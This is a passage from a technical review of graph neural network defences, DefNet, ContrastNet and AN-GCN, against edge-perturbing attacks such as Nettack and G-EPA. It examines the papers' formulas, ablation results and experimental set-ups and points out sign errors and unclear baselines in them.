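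Such a coordinate would help detect an attack, but it is less clear why it should help classify the attacked node correctly. Contrastive learning usually generates altered versions of the same input and trains the network to represent them alike, so that the representation ignores such alterations (Guerranti, Yi and colleagues, 2023, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*). DefNet instead treats the attacked version as a mismatch and trains the network to distinguish it from the clean one. A classifier could use the extra information to rely less on suspicious neighbours, but the objective doesn't require this and contains no class labels. Wang and colleagues give a standard classification loss in their preliminaries but don't explain how they combine it with this objective.

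### What the generator might be

The description of the generator is also incomplete. A perturbation function turns the clean graph into an attacked one, and the encoder computes $h'_v$ from the result. The generator $G$ then receives $h'_v$ and the summary. Wang and colleagues write only that the perturbation function "can be defined similarly to" Nettack. They don't specify how many edges it changes during training, which nodes it targets or how often it recomputes the attack, and they give no architecture for the generator.

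Taken literally, the formula describes a generator that transforms embeddings and lowers the objective by making its output look clean. Because no budget restricts it, the generator may produce vectors that no permitted set of edge changes could cause. If it became good enough, the discriminator could do no better than output ½ for every input, and training would no longer teach the encoder anything about forged edges. The designs with an extra class have a similar problem when their generator becomes too realistic.

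Alternatively, $G$ could stand for the whole process of choosing edges. Training would then resemble worst-case adversarial training, except that the generator would choose edge changes that escape detection instead of those that cause the most errors. The generator would also need a way to learn through yes-or-no decisions about edges, and the paper doesn't describe one.

On either reading, the training attack seems to resemble Nettack, the strongest attack in the tests. Some of the measured improvement may come from training on a similar attack, but not all of it can, since accuracy also rose under random edge changes and a gradient attack.

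### How much the GAN adds

The experiments use Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs. The node and edge counts for Cora match those of Cora-ML. The 200 target nodes are 50 that the model classified correctly with high confidence, 50 that it classified correctly with low confidence and 100 chosen at random. As in the original Nettack experiments, the attack budget for each target is its degree plus two. The figures are averages over five random splits of the nodes, without any measure of spread.

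Wang and colleagues measured the following shares of targets classified correctly with the GCN. The fourth column shows results with the altered encoder added. The fifth shows results with both the encoder and contrastive training, which takes its mismatched pairs from a noise distribution. The last column shows the full method, which uses the generator instead of noise.

| Dataset | Attack | GCN | Altered encoder | With noise-based contrast | Full DefNet |
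|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | none | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Cora | random | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Cora | gradient (FGSM) | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Cora | Nettack | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| PolBlogs | Nettack | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from the altered encoder and from noise-based contrast, which needs no generator. On Cora under Nettack, accuracy rises by 0.59, of which the encoder contributes 0.14, noise-based contrast 0.23 and the generator 0.22. The generator's share of the gain is 37% on Cora, 32% on Citeseer and 22% on PolBlogs. With GraphSAGE in place of the GCN, its shares are 41%, 28% and 24%.

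Even this last step does not isolate the effect of the GAN, because it both takes mismatched pairs from attacked graphs instead of noise and trains a generator against the discriminator. Running the contrastive objective on attacked embeddings without a generator would separate the two changes. If that version reached 0.60 on Cora, training the generator against the discriminator would have contributed nothing. A comparison with an ordinary GCN trained on Nettack's altered graphs and the correct labels would also be useful. Neither the 2019 nor the 2022 paper includes these experiments.

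The 2022 experiments do add contrastive training to an unaltered encoder. Under Nettack, a GCN trained this way classified 0.27 of the Cora targets correctly with noise and 0.32 with the generator. With the altered encoder, replacing noise with the generator had raised accuracy from 0.38 to 0.60. If the 200 targets are the total over all splits, a difference of 0.05 is about one standard error, so chance could explain it. But this is the smallest gain from the generator over noise in the 2022 results. On the unaltered encoder, the gain was between 0.11 and 0.19 for the GCN on Citeseer and PolBlogs and for GraphSAGE on all three datasets. The generator (or the attacked graphs that come with it) therefore usually helps in these measurements, though the size of the gain depends on the encoder.

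### The labelled share and the baseline

Wang and colleagues state that they labelled 80% of the nodes and split these equally between training and validation. On Cora, this gives 1,124 training labels, compared with the usual 140 (20 per class). Having so many labels makes the test easier in one respect. It also doesn't fit the reason given for adversarial contrastive learning, which is that scarce training data leave a GNN vulnerable.

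The original Nettack experiments used the opposite proportions, with 20% of nodes labelled and 80% unlabelled. Yet the results for the undefended GCN agree to two decimal places in 11 of 12 entries, across three datasets, each tested with no attack and under three attacks. The exception is random edges on Cora, with 0.60 instead of 0.61. Such close agreement would be surprising if one GCN had been trained on four times as many labels as the other. The number of targets also suggests a connection to the original experiments, which chose 40 targets in each of five splits, 200 in total, in the same proportions of high-confidence, low-confidence and random nodes.

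There are two likely explanations. The two percentages may have been accidentally swapped, in which case the set-up was the usual one and the comparison may be fair. Or the GCN figures may come from the earlier paper, while the versions with DefNet's components ran with 80% of nodes labelled. The defended models would then have had four times as many training labels as the baseline, and part of their apparent gain would come from the extra labels. The published description isn't enough to tell which is right. Comparisons between DefNet's own versions are more reliable, because those presumably used the same split.

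### Which model the attacks were computed on

Wang and colleagues also do not specify the model on which they computed the attacks. They describe the procedure as similar to Nettack's, which suggests that they computed static attacks on a surrogate model and then transferred them. Mujkanovic and colleagues found transferred attacks so common in research on graph defences that researchers often use them without mentioning it.

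With a transferred attack, a model can appear robust only because it differs from the surrogate. The DefNet results may show this effect. On Cora under Nettack, an ordinary GraphSAGE classified 0.16 of the targets correctly, slightly more than the 0.15 of the GCN with the altered encoder. In the original Nettack experiments, column networks, which are also undefended, reached 0.17 on Cora, 0.20 on Citeseer and 0.47 on PolBlogs, all higher than the altered encoder's scores. The 0.14 that the encoder added could therefore be a side effect of its unusual structure.

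In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, the gradient attack PRBCD, using a GCN as its surrogate, beat Nettack against GCNs in 10 of 15 evasion settings but was much less effective against victims with a different architecture. GraphSAGE was the most resistant of the four undefended models. The full DefNet's score of 0.60 could therefore drop if an attacker computed the edge changes on DefNet itself. Neither paper reports such a test.

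It is also unclear whether the tests use evasion or poisoning attacks. The 2019 problem statement describes evasion, while the 2022 version describes poisoning but reports the same Nettack results. Under poisoning, the discriminator learns to accept embeddings of nodes with false neighbours as clean, unless the defender also has a clean copy of the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues raise this problem for worst-case adversarial training, which could reinforce the attack if the graph is already poisoned.

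### Random edges on PolBlogs

On PolBlogs, the gradient attack FGSM reduced the undefended GCN's accuracy to 0.41, while random edge changes reduced it to 0.36. This is odd because an attack that optimises its choices should do at least as much damage as one that picks at random. The same two numbers appear in the original Nettack experiments, so DefNet did not cause the discrepancy.

The random attack uses the true classes to choose which edges to change. It adds edges from the target to nodes of other classes and, in DefNet's version, may also delete edges to nodes of the target's own class. PolBlogs has only two classes, so all the added edges push the prediction toward the same wrong class. The average degree is about 27, and a typical target gets 29 changes. If all its real neighbours share its class and the attacker adds 29 edges, its neighbourhood contains 29 nodes of the wrong class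 and 28 of the right one, counting the target itself. The node features in PolBlogs identify each node but carry no information about its class, so a GCN depends entirely on the edges.

Random edges did less damage on Cora, where the GCN kept an accuracy of 0.60. A typical target there gets about eight changes, spread over six wrong classes, and the words in each paper's abstract also indicate its topic. FGSM relies on gradients, which sometimes have the wrong sign for the effect of an edge flip. Other optimised attacks can succeed on PolBlogs, where Nettack reduced the GCN's accuracy to 0.06. DefNet's accuracy of 0.74 against FGSM on PolBlogs is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

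In the baselines added in 2022, ordinary supervised training on randomly generated samples raised the GCN's accuracy under random edges on this dataset from 0.36 to 0.80, the same score the full DefNet had reached in 2019. But when Wang and colleagues trained the altered encoder the same way, its accuracy was only 0.42. They don't discuss why an encoder designed for robustness would lose almost all of this benefit. Under Nettack, the ordinary GCN trained on random samples scored just 0.10, so accuracy under random edges is a poor guide to accuracy under edges chosen by an attacker.

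Simple attacks sometimes beat optimised ones on defended models. Ngo and colleagues tested a gradient-free attack that selects nodes by their degree and features. On homophilous graphs, it ranked last on average against undefended models, but against three defences it caused the most errors in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. A likely reason is that the other attacks were fitted to undefended surrogates and lost their advantage when the victim model changed. A defence tested against only a few transferred attacks may therefore have weaknesses that a simpler attack would expose.

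### ContrastNet

ContrastNet keeps DefNet's basic design but changes several details. It replaces the aggregation step only in GNNs that use a sum or a maximum, so the GCN keeps its own averaging. It applies the bottleneck only once, after the last layer, and halves the dimension there. It uses four layers by default instead of three. When the discriminator scores an attacked node, it compares the node with the summary of the attacked graph instead of that of the clean graph.

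The most visible change is in the objective. DefNet minimises over the generator and maximises over the discriminator, while ContrastNet does the reverse:

$$\min_D\;\max_G\;\;\mathbb E\big[\log D(h_v\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\log\big(1-D(G(h'_v\mid s'))\big)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the summary of the attacked graph. Wang and colleagues explain that, unlike in an ordinary GAN, the generator now produces adversarial samples as "hard negative samples", meaning mismatched examples that are difficult to recognise. The printed formula does something else. A discriminator that minimises it lowers the scores of clean nodes and raises those of generated ones, so the meaning of the score is reversed. The generator, which now maximises, lowers the score of its own output. Since low scores now belong to clean nodes, it is still trying to look clean, as in 2019. The new objective also has no finite minimum,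 because $\log D$ falls without limit as $D$ approaches zero. The formula may contain a sign error, and the code could be doing something more sensible.

The 2022 experiments add two defences for comparison, training on random samples and defensive distillation, a method from image classification that smooths a network's predictions. Distillation on the ordinary GCN reached 0.19 on Cora under Nettack. Both added defences are rather weak competitors. Several defences made for graphs had appeared by then, and Wang and colleagues discuss one that represents nodes as Gaussian distributions, but they don't compare ContrastNet with any of them. The experiments use the same three attacks as in 2019 and omit Mettack, although the paper cites it.

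The 2019 and 2022 tables have 96 settings in common, covering two GNNs, four training versions and three datasets, with no attack and under three attacks. The results are also identical to two decimal places in 90 of these settings, including all 24 under Nettack. Retraining a model with another layer, a relocated bottleneck and a different objective would normally change many of these figures at least slightly. The paper doesn't explain the agreement. Most of the numbers were probably carried over, so ContrastNet's results can't count as a second measurement of the method.

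### Outside tests and related methods

No known study has independently reproduced DefNet or ContrastNet. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not include DefNet in their catalogue of 49 defences, and they attacked none of the methods in the category closest to it, which covers training on adversarially altered graphs. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to guess the generator's architecture, the strength of the training attack and the weight of the classification loss.

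*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports evasion tests on Cora and Pubmed of three related contrastive methods, including Deep Graph Infomax, whose scoring function DefNet also uses. Their accuracy dropped significantly as the attack budget rose from zero to five edges per target, under both random changes and Nettack. It is therefore somewhat surprising that contrast with noise alone more than doubled accuracy in the DefNet experiments, from 0.15 to 0.38 on Cora, even though the average attack budget was larger.

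Guerranti and colleagues computed adaptive attacks directly on the contrastive models. The task was to classify whole graphs, and the attacker could change 5% of the edges. Averaged over three datasets, a GCN lost 50% of its clean accuracy, while the contrastive methods GraphCL, InfoGraph and AD-GCL lost 57%, 66% and 69%. AD-GCL had the largest average loss even though it chooses its training alterations adversarially. On one of the datasets, however, all three contrastive methods lost less than the GCN. None of them trains a discriminator to separate clean embeddings from attacked ones, so the results don't refute DefNet. But they give no reason to expect that contrastive training alone would protect DefNet from an adaptive attack.

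## Generating node positions so that the classifier reads no edges

DefNet's classifier still reads the graph's edges, so an attacker who changes them also changes its input. AN-GCN, short for anonymous graph convolutional network, takes the edges away from the trained classifier. A generator turns random noise into a position for each node, and the classifier uses these positions instead of computing them from the edges. The design first appeared in a preprint, *AN-GCN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020). The journal version, *AN-GCN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), went online in May 2022 and reports an accuracy of 82.7% without access to edges. (NAGNN comes from a different group, whose first author is also named Liu.)

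Liu and colleagues argue that GCNs are vulnerable because they read the edges, and they support this with a general attack. The attack freezes a trained GCN's weights, starts from a graph with every possible edge and trains a matrix that decides which edges to keep. The loss falls when the GCN outputs the labels that the attacker wants, and a penalty discourages changes to the original graph. Since this has the same form as training a GCN, they conclude that an attacker can always control the output through the edges. This conclusion is too strong, because training can fail and the argument doesn't limit how many edges the attacker may change. But changing edges can't affect a classifier that doesn't read them, so the design is still worth trying.

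### The Laplacian and node positions

Let $L$ be the graph Laplacian, with degrees on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. If $x$ assigns a number to each node, then

$$(Lx)_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}(x_i-x_j),\qquad x^\top Lx=\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}(x_i-x_j)^2 .$$

The left formula compares each node with its neighbours. The right one adds up the squared differences along the edges, so it is small when linked nodes have similar values.

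An eigenvector of $L$ is an assignment $u$ that $L$ only rescales, so that $Lu=\lambda u$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A graph with $N$ nodes has $N$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) compares the eigenvalues to frequencies. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue changes slowly along the edges, and one with a large eigenvalue tends to jump between neighbours.

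Take a path of three nodes, with edges 1–2 and 2–3. Its Laplacian is

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The columns below are the eigenvectors.

| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.577 | 0.707 | 0.408 |
| Node 2 | 0.577 | 0 | −0.816 |
| Node 3 | 0.577 | −0.707 | 0.408 |

For an eigenvector of length 1, the sum of squared differences along the edges equals the eigenvalue. The middle column gives $0.707^2+0.707^2=1$, and the last gives $1.225^2+1.225^2=3$.

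These columns form the matrix $U$. Liu and colleagues take row $n$ of $U$, written $u(n)$, as the position of node $n$, so node 1 has the position (0.577, 0.707, 0.408). The first coordinate is the same for every node in a connected graph, so it carries no information about location. The second coordinate orders the three nodes along the path. In a graph the size of Cora-ML, each position has 2,810 coordinates.

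### What one new edge does to the positions

Adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 turns the path into a triangle. The eigenvector with $\lambda=1$ has the values 0.707 and −0.707 at the ends of the new edge, so the edge adds $1.414^2=2$ to its sum of squared differences and raises its eigenvalue from 1 to 3. The last eigenvector has the same value at both ends, so its eigenvalue stays at 3. All three columns of the table are still eigenvectors, so every node can keep exactly the same position after the edge is added.

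It can also move them a long way, because the triangle's eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3, and a repeated eigenvalue doesn't have unique eigenvectors. For the eigenvalue 3, we can use any two perpendicular vectors of length 1 whose entries each sum to zero. With (0, 0.707, −0.707) and (−0.816, 0.408, 0.408), for example, node 1's position becomes (0.577, 0, −0.816), which was node 2's position in the path. The graph doesn't determine which pair to use, so the positions depend on the software that computes the eigenvectors. In general, the edges don't fully determine the positions, and recovering the edges from the positions also requires the eigenvalues.

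Even when all eigenvalues differ, the sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, point out that $k$ eigenvectors allow $2^k$ choices of sign. They also found repeated eigenvalues in 64% of the graphs in ZINC, a dataset of molecules. The eigenvalue 0 appears once for every disconnected part of a graph, so a graph in several parts always has a repeated eigenvalue. According to *On the Expressive Power of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (2024), the ambiguity in choosing eigenvectors causes unstable training and poor generalisation.

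Lim and colleagues remove the ambiguity by giving the network a projection matrix $VV^\top$ for each eigenvalue, where the columns of $V$ are that eigenvalue's eigenvectors. For the triangle's repeated eigenvalue, every choice of eigenvectors gives the same matrix, with 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. AN-GCN is older than this solution and uses the eigenvectors directly. It computes them once, for a single graph, so they stay the same throughout a training run. But if the defender retrained it after adding one edge, the new positions might differ greatly from the old ones.

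### Spectral convolution

The same matrix $U$ converts between node values and frequencies. The graph Fourier transform $U^\top x$ measures how much of each eigenvector $x$ contains. A spectral convolution multiplies each of these amounts by a weight and then converts the result back into node values:

$$U\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)\,U^\top x .$$

Suppose that $x$ represents one unit of heat at node 1 of the path, so it is 1 there and 0 at the other two nodes. Its transform is (0.577, 0.707, 0.408), which is node 1's position. Shuman and colleagues explain that the weights $\theta_i=e^{-\lambda_i\tau}$ describe heat flowing along the edges for a time $\tau$. At $\tau=1$ these weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.050. Multiplying the transform by them and converting back gives 0.53 of the heat at node 1, 0.32 at node 2 and 0.16 at node 3.

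The GCN's averaging matrix $\hat A$ is also a filter of this kind. Its weights are $1-\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $I-\hat A$, a normalised Laplacian of the graph with an edge added from each node to itself. It combines each node's features only with those of its direct neighbours. More generally, Shuman and colleagues show that a filter whose weights are a polynomial of degree $k$ in $\lambda$ only combines values from nodes at most $k$ steps apart. AN-GCN instead learns a separate weight for each eigenvector, so a single layer can combine features from the whole graph.

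Separate weights bring back the problem of repeated eigenvalues. Reversing an eigenvector's sign doesn't affect a spectral convolution, because each eigenvector appears in the formula twice and the signs cancel. But Lim and colleagues guarantee the same for the choice of eigenvectors for a repeated eigenvalue only when the weights are a function of the eigenvalue, as in the heat filter. With the weights (0, 1, 0) on the triangle, the original eigenvectors turn the node values (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0, −0.5). With the same graph, weights and node values, the alternative eigenvectors give (0, 0, 0).

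### The node localisation theorem

Liu and colleagues base AN-GCN on what they call the node localisation theorem, which states that a GCN "locates the node α according to u(α)". They don't define "locates" formally. Their proof models the change in node $\alpha$'s feature from one training epoch to the next and describes it as the vibration of a signal.

They begin by assuming that the features follow the equation for heat flow on a graph, $df/dt=-kLf$, with the training epoch as the time $t$. From this they obtain

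$$f_\alpha[t]=c_1u_1(\alpha)\,e^{\lambda_1 t}+\dots+c_Nu_N(\alpha)\,e^{\lambda_N t},$$

where $u_i(\alpha)$ is the $i$-th coordinate of the node's position and the $c_i$ are constants. Next they add factors for the trainable parameters, apply a Fourier transform over the epochs and convert back. To connect the result with a GCN, they write the GCN's output for node $\alpha$ as

$$\sigma\big(u(\alpha)\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta)\,U^\top X\big),$$

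treat everything to the right of $u(\alpha)$ as constant, and drop the non-linear function. This leaves a weighted sum of the $u_i(\alpha)$, which has the same form as the heat solution, so they conclude that the signal model applies to GCN training. In that model, they argue, $u(\alpha)$ is the only quantity that comes from the graph, and a GCN must therefore use it to locate the node.

Several of these steps are heuristic. Heat flow describes values spreading along edges, whereas training changes a network's weights by gradient descent, and nothing in the proof shows that the two follow the same equation. The journal version adds that GCNs pass messages in a way that resembles the equation, but this comparison treats the network's layers as time, while the proof applies it to epochs. The journal version also states that it replaces the non-linearity with a linear activation, which the preprint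 did without comment. Two expressions can also have the same form without describing the same process.

The supposed constants also depend on the graph. In the GCN's output, the part to the right of $u(\alpha)$ contains $U^\top$, which holds the positions of all the nodes. In the heat equation, $c_i$ is the amount of eigenvector $i$ in the starting values. The proof drops this dependence by setting every $c_i$ to 1 at the start of training, which makes the initial signal proportional to the sum of the node's coordinates. For node 1 of the path, that sum is 1.69, but reversing the sign of the middle eigenvector lowers it to 0.28. A GCN's output can't depend on an eigenvector's arbitrary sign, so the formula can't describe that output.

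The printed solution also has a sign error. The exponent should be $-k\lambda_i t$. With the printed sign and $t=1$, the unit of heat on node 1 would become 5.0, −6.4 and 2.3 at the three nodes instead of spreading out. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, which is only about which quantities appear in the formula.

AN-GCN needs only a much weaker result than the theorem claims. In a spectral convolution, the part to the right of $u(\alpha)$ is the same for all nodes, so only $u(\alpha)$ distinguishes one node's output from another's. This follows from matrix multiplication and holds even with the non-linear function included. Replacing $u(\alpha)$ with a generated vector therefore gives control over that node's output. The shared part still contains the rest of the graph, so a model without edges must also replace $U^\top$.

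Liu and colleagues also test the theorem on Cora. In one experiment they shrank the positions of a node and 16 of its best-connected neighbours, one at a time, by between 1% and 50%. The node's embedding moved markedly only when they shrank its own position. This follows from the multiplication, since halving $u(\alpha)$ roughly halves the output, so the result doesn't support the vibration model in particular.

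In another experiment they deleted a node, joined its former neighbours to one another and compared the positions before and after, repeating this for each of the 500 nodes with the most connections. The positions of direct neighbours changed most, and the changes shrank with distance from the deleted node. This fits the idea that positions depend on the surrounding edges, but the measure is rather rough. It compares eigenvectors of the same rank in the two graphs, and deleting a node leaves one fewer eigenvector, so those of equal rank may not correspond.

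### One noise distribution for each node

An ordinary GAN draws its noise from a single distribution, and any realistic output will do. AN-GCN needs a position for one particular node at a time, so Liu and colleagues give each node its own noise distribution. These are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma_z$, spaced along a line so that they hardly overlap. The centre for node $n$ is

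$$\mu_n=(2n-N-1)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre at which the density has fallen to a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. Neighbouring centres lie $2r$ apart, so two neighbouring curves cross at the height $\varepsilon$.

Both versions print $r=2\sigma_z\sqrt{\log(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_z\varepsilon)}$, which can't be right. A Gaussian's density is at most $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_z)$, and a usable threshold has to lie below this maximum. The product inside the logarithm is then less than 1, so the logarithm is negative and has no real square root. Setting the density equal to the threshold gives the correct formula:

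$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_z}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma_z^2}=\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=\sigma_z\sqrt{-2\ln\!\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_z\varepsilon\big)} .$$

For $\sigma_z=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $r$ is about 2.7. The printed formula has a sign error and a misplaced factor of 2, and correcting only the sign would give 3.8. The exact value hardly matters, since any spacing that keeps the distributions apart works.

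With three nodes and $r=2.7$, the centres are at −5.4, 0 and 5.4, so a draw of 4.9 clearly belongs to node 3. For 2,810 nodes, the centres run from about −7,600 to 7,600. At this threshold, about 99.3% of draws fall within their own node's interval, so anyone who sees the noise can nearly always tell which node it stands for. The noise works like an identification number with a small random error. The order of the numbers is arbitrary, so papers 17 and 18 are next to each other on the line whether or not they have anything in common.

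The generator $G$, a fully connected network, then maps the noise $Z_n$ to a vector with $N$ coordinates, the generated position $u^G(n)=G(Z_n)$. In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to imitate a distribution of real examples, such as photographs of faces. Here each node has only one real position once $U$ is fixed, so the generator behaves more like a lookup table that tolerates small errors in its input.

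### The discriminator is the classifier

AN-GCN's discriminator is a single spectral convolution followed by a linear layer. For a node at position $p$, it computes one score per class,

$$y(p,B)=\sigma\big(p\,\Theta\,B\,X\,W\big),$$

where $\Theta$ is the diagonal matrix of trainable spectral weights, $X$ holds the features of all the nodes, and $W$ holds the trainable weights that turn features into class scores. With $p=u(v)$ and $B=U^\top$ this is an ordinary spectral classifier that depends on the edges. During training, $B$ starts out equal to $U^\top$ and gradually changes into a matrix of generated positions.

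The $K+1$ designs have an extra output for generated data, but AN-GCN has only the $K$ real classes. Its discriminator separates generated from real positions by giving the generated ones wrong labels. If $c_v$ is the class of node $v$, $w$ is another node drawn at random and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the two objectives are

$$L_D=\ell\big(y(u(v),U^\top),\,c_v\big)+\ell\big(y(u^G(v),B),\,c_w\big),\qquad L_G=\ell\big(y(u^G(v),B),\,c_v\big).$$

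The discriminator lowers $L_D$ by classifying the node correctly at its real position and giving it the other node's class at its generated position. The generator lowers $L_G$ when the discriminator classifies the generated position correctly. NAGNN's generator has the same goal. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work of theirs in which using other classes as labels for generated samples made training converge faster. (In $L_D$, both versions print the features of node $v$ alone in place of $X$, but the matrix dimensions only fit if the features of all nodes enter.)

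The text describes the wrong labels as other random categories, but the formula draws another node, which may belong to the same class. With seven equally common classes, this would happen about one time in seven. So if the discriminator can tell that a position is generated, it does best by predicting each class in proportion to its frequency in the graph.

Suppose instead that the generated positions match the real ones exactly, and that $B$ still equals $U^\top$. Both terms of $L_D$ then apply to the same output, half the time with the correct label and half with a random one. A sufficiently flexible discriminator would give the correct class a probability of $\tfrac12(1+\tfrac17)\approx0.57$ and each of the others about 0.07, so it would be less confident but still choose the right class. A perfect generator therefore does less harm here than in the $K+1$ design, where it makes the generated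 data useless for improving the classifier.

### The generator need not learn the real positions

Liu and colleagues write that the generator's output approximates the distribution of true positions, but $L_G$ has no term that compares the two. It only measures whether the discriminator predicts the right class.

Suppose the nodes of the path have features 1, 0 and −1, $B$ equals $U^\top$, all spectral weights are 1, and the classifier uses a single score that favours the positive class when it is above zero. Then $\Theta BXW$ is the column (0, 1.414, 0), and before any non-linear step the three nodes score 1, 0 and −1 at their real positions. Node 1 belongs to the positive class, so its loss is 0.31 if the logistic function converts scores into probabilities. The position (5, 0.707, −3) is far from node 1's real position but gives the same score. Changing the second coordinate to 2 raises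 the score to 2.83 and lowers the loss to 0.06, so the generator does better by moving away from the true position.

Larger graphs leave even more freedom. With 2,810 coordinates and seven class scores, a position can change in at least 2,803 independent directions without affecting the scores for given weights. All the nodes in a class could share one generated position. The generator therefore learns positions that lead to the right labels, so it matters which nodes' labels it is trained on. The algorithm doesn't specify whether $v$ must be drawn from the labelled nodes.

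### Replacing the true positions step by step

Generating the position $p$ alone would leave the edges in the model, because $B$ starts as a copy of the true positions. Column $v$ of $B$ is the position of node $v$. Each time the generator produces a new position for that node, AN-GCN moves the column a fraction $q$ of the way towards it:

$$b_v\;\leftarrow\;b_v+q\,\big(u^G(v)-b_v\big).$$

If $q$ is 0.1, the true position makes up 35% of the column after ten updates and 0.5% after fifty. Because this share falls gradually, the discriminator has time to adjust its weights.

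The printed algorithm initialises this matrix as $U$ instead of $U^\top$. Column $v$ would then be an eigenvector, and the update would mix it with a node position, which makes little sense. For node 1 of the path, the update would start from (0.577, 0.577, 0.577) instead of (0.577, 0.707, 0.408). Both versions probably just omit a transpose.

With the matrix initialised as $U^\top$, the full training procedure has the following steps.

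1. Compute $U$ from the clean graph and set $B=U^\top$.
2. At the start of each discriminator epoch, pick a node $v$ at random, draw its noise $Z_v$ and generate the position $u^G(v)$.
3. Move column $v$ of $B$ towards the generated position.
4. Compute the class scores for the generated position, using $B$, and for the real position, using $U^\top$.
5. Take a gradient step on the discriminator's weights, $\Theta$ and $W$, to reduce $L_D$.
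6. Freeze the discriminator and train the generator for several epochs on the same node. Each epoch draws fresh noise, computes the scores with $B$ and takes a gradient step to reduce $L_G$.
7. Return to step 2 with another random node, until the set number of discriminator epochs is complete.

As described, this procedure updates only one column of $B$ per discriminator epoch. The preprint mentions 1,500 epochs of training on Cora. With 2,810 nodes and one random node per epoch, about 59% of the nodes would never be selected, and their columns would still hold their true positions at the end. Most of the other columns would have changed only once or twice. The trained model would then still contain much information about the edges. The code may well process many nodes per epoch, which could remove the true positions almost completely, but neither version specifies this or gives the value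 of $q$.

Training needs the real edges, since step 4 uses the true $U$ every time. Liu and colleagues assume the user can guarantee a clean training graph, and they treat poisoning as a secondary concern.

### What the trained model takes as input

After training, generated positions take the place of $U$ on both sides of the spectral convolution. The preprint writes the result as

$$Y=\begin{bmatrix}G(Z_1)\\\vdots\\G(Z_N)\end{bmatrix}\Theta\,\big[\,G(Z_1)^\top,\dots,G(Z_N)^\top\big]\,X\,W ,$$

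and then shortens it to a function whose only input is the list of node indices from 1 to $N$. The longer formula still contains the features $X$, however. The journal version leaves out this derivation and describes the classifier more accurately as using node indices and features. The edges appear in neither formula, and the security claim rests on their absence.

The formula differs slightly from the model that the algorithm trained. During training, the right-hand matrix was $B$, a running mixture of true positions and older generated ones. In the formula, that matrix contains the generator's latest output, so the formula and the trained model give the same predictions only if $B$ has converged to that output by the end of training.

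Multiplying out one row of the formula shows what remains of graph convolution:

$$Y_v=\sum_{m=1}^{N}\big[G(Z_v)\,\Theta\,G(Z_m)^\top\big]\,x_m W .$$

Here $x_m$ is the feature vector of node $m$, and the expression in brackets is a number that determines how much node $m$ contributes to the scores of node $v$. In the heat example, these numbers were 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16 and depended on the path's edges, whereas in AN-GCN they depend on generated positions. The trained model therefore still combines features from many nodes, using a complete set of connections that it has learned.

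A node's own features contribute one of the $N$ terms. If all features stay the same, only the node's index and the random draw determine its class. With the threshold of 0.01 used above, about 0.7% of draws fall outside their node's interval, or roughly 19 nodes each time the model classifies a 2,810-node graph. These nodes may get the wrong class, depending on how sharply the generator's output changes between intervals.

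The design also fixes the number of nodes. The generator outputs $N$ coordinates, $\Theta$ has $N$ weights, and each node has its own interval on the noise line. A paper added to a citation network after training has no coordinate, weight or interval, and the model can't use its citations to place it among the others. AN-GCN therefore works only in the transductive setting, and adding nodes requires retraining. Liu and colleagues leave graphs that change over time to future research.

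## What removing the edges protects, and what the tests measured

Liu and colleagues treat access to the edges as a permission that a graph database grants to the model. In one of their examples, a lender predicts its customers' credit from a social network. The database must show the model who is connected to whom, and an attacker who alters those records can improve a customer's predicted credit. AN-GCN works without this permission, so an attacker should have no edges to exploit. Liu and colleagues prefer this to training on attacked graphs because graphs have no natural limit on an attacker's changes, whereas changes to images must be too small to see.

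To show that reading edges is dangerous in the first place, they built the general edge-perturbing attack (G-EPA), which the previous section mentioned briefly.

### How the general attack works

The attacker in G-EPA has a copy of the target GCN with its trained weights, so this is a white-box attack. It keeps these weights frozen and adjusts a symmetric matrix of edges $A'$, starting from the original adjacency matrix $A$, to reduce

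$$\text{loss}(\text{GCN output on }A',\ \text{wanted classes})\;+\;\sum_{i,j}\,(A_{ij}-A'_{ij}).$$

The attacker chooses the wanted classes for the targets, while the wanted classes for all other nodes are their original ones. Every entry must also be 0 or 1. With a single target, G-EPA changes only edges that aren't connected to the target, like the influencer version of Nettack. With several targets, it may also change their own edges, at an extra penalty.

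The sum on the right should discourage changes, but as printed, a deleted edge raises it and an added edge lowers it, so ten additions and ten deletions cancel out. If the attack adds more edges than it deletes, the penalty becomes negative, which rewards adding more. Taking absolute values would fix this, and the code may well do so. The results don't show whether it does, because Liu and colleagues report neither a budget nor the number of changed edges. They only call the number insignificant in an example with one target.

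The preprint by Liu and colleagues reports the following attack success rates, measured as the percentage of targets misclassified. ChebNet is a spectral GNN whose filters are polynomials.

| Number of targets | GCN | ChebNet | GAT | GraphSAGE | DeepRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
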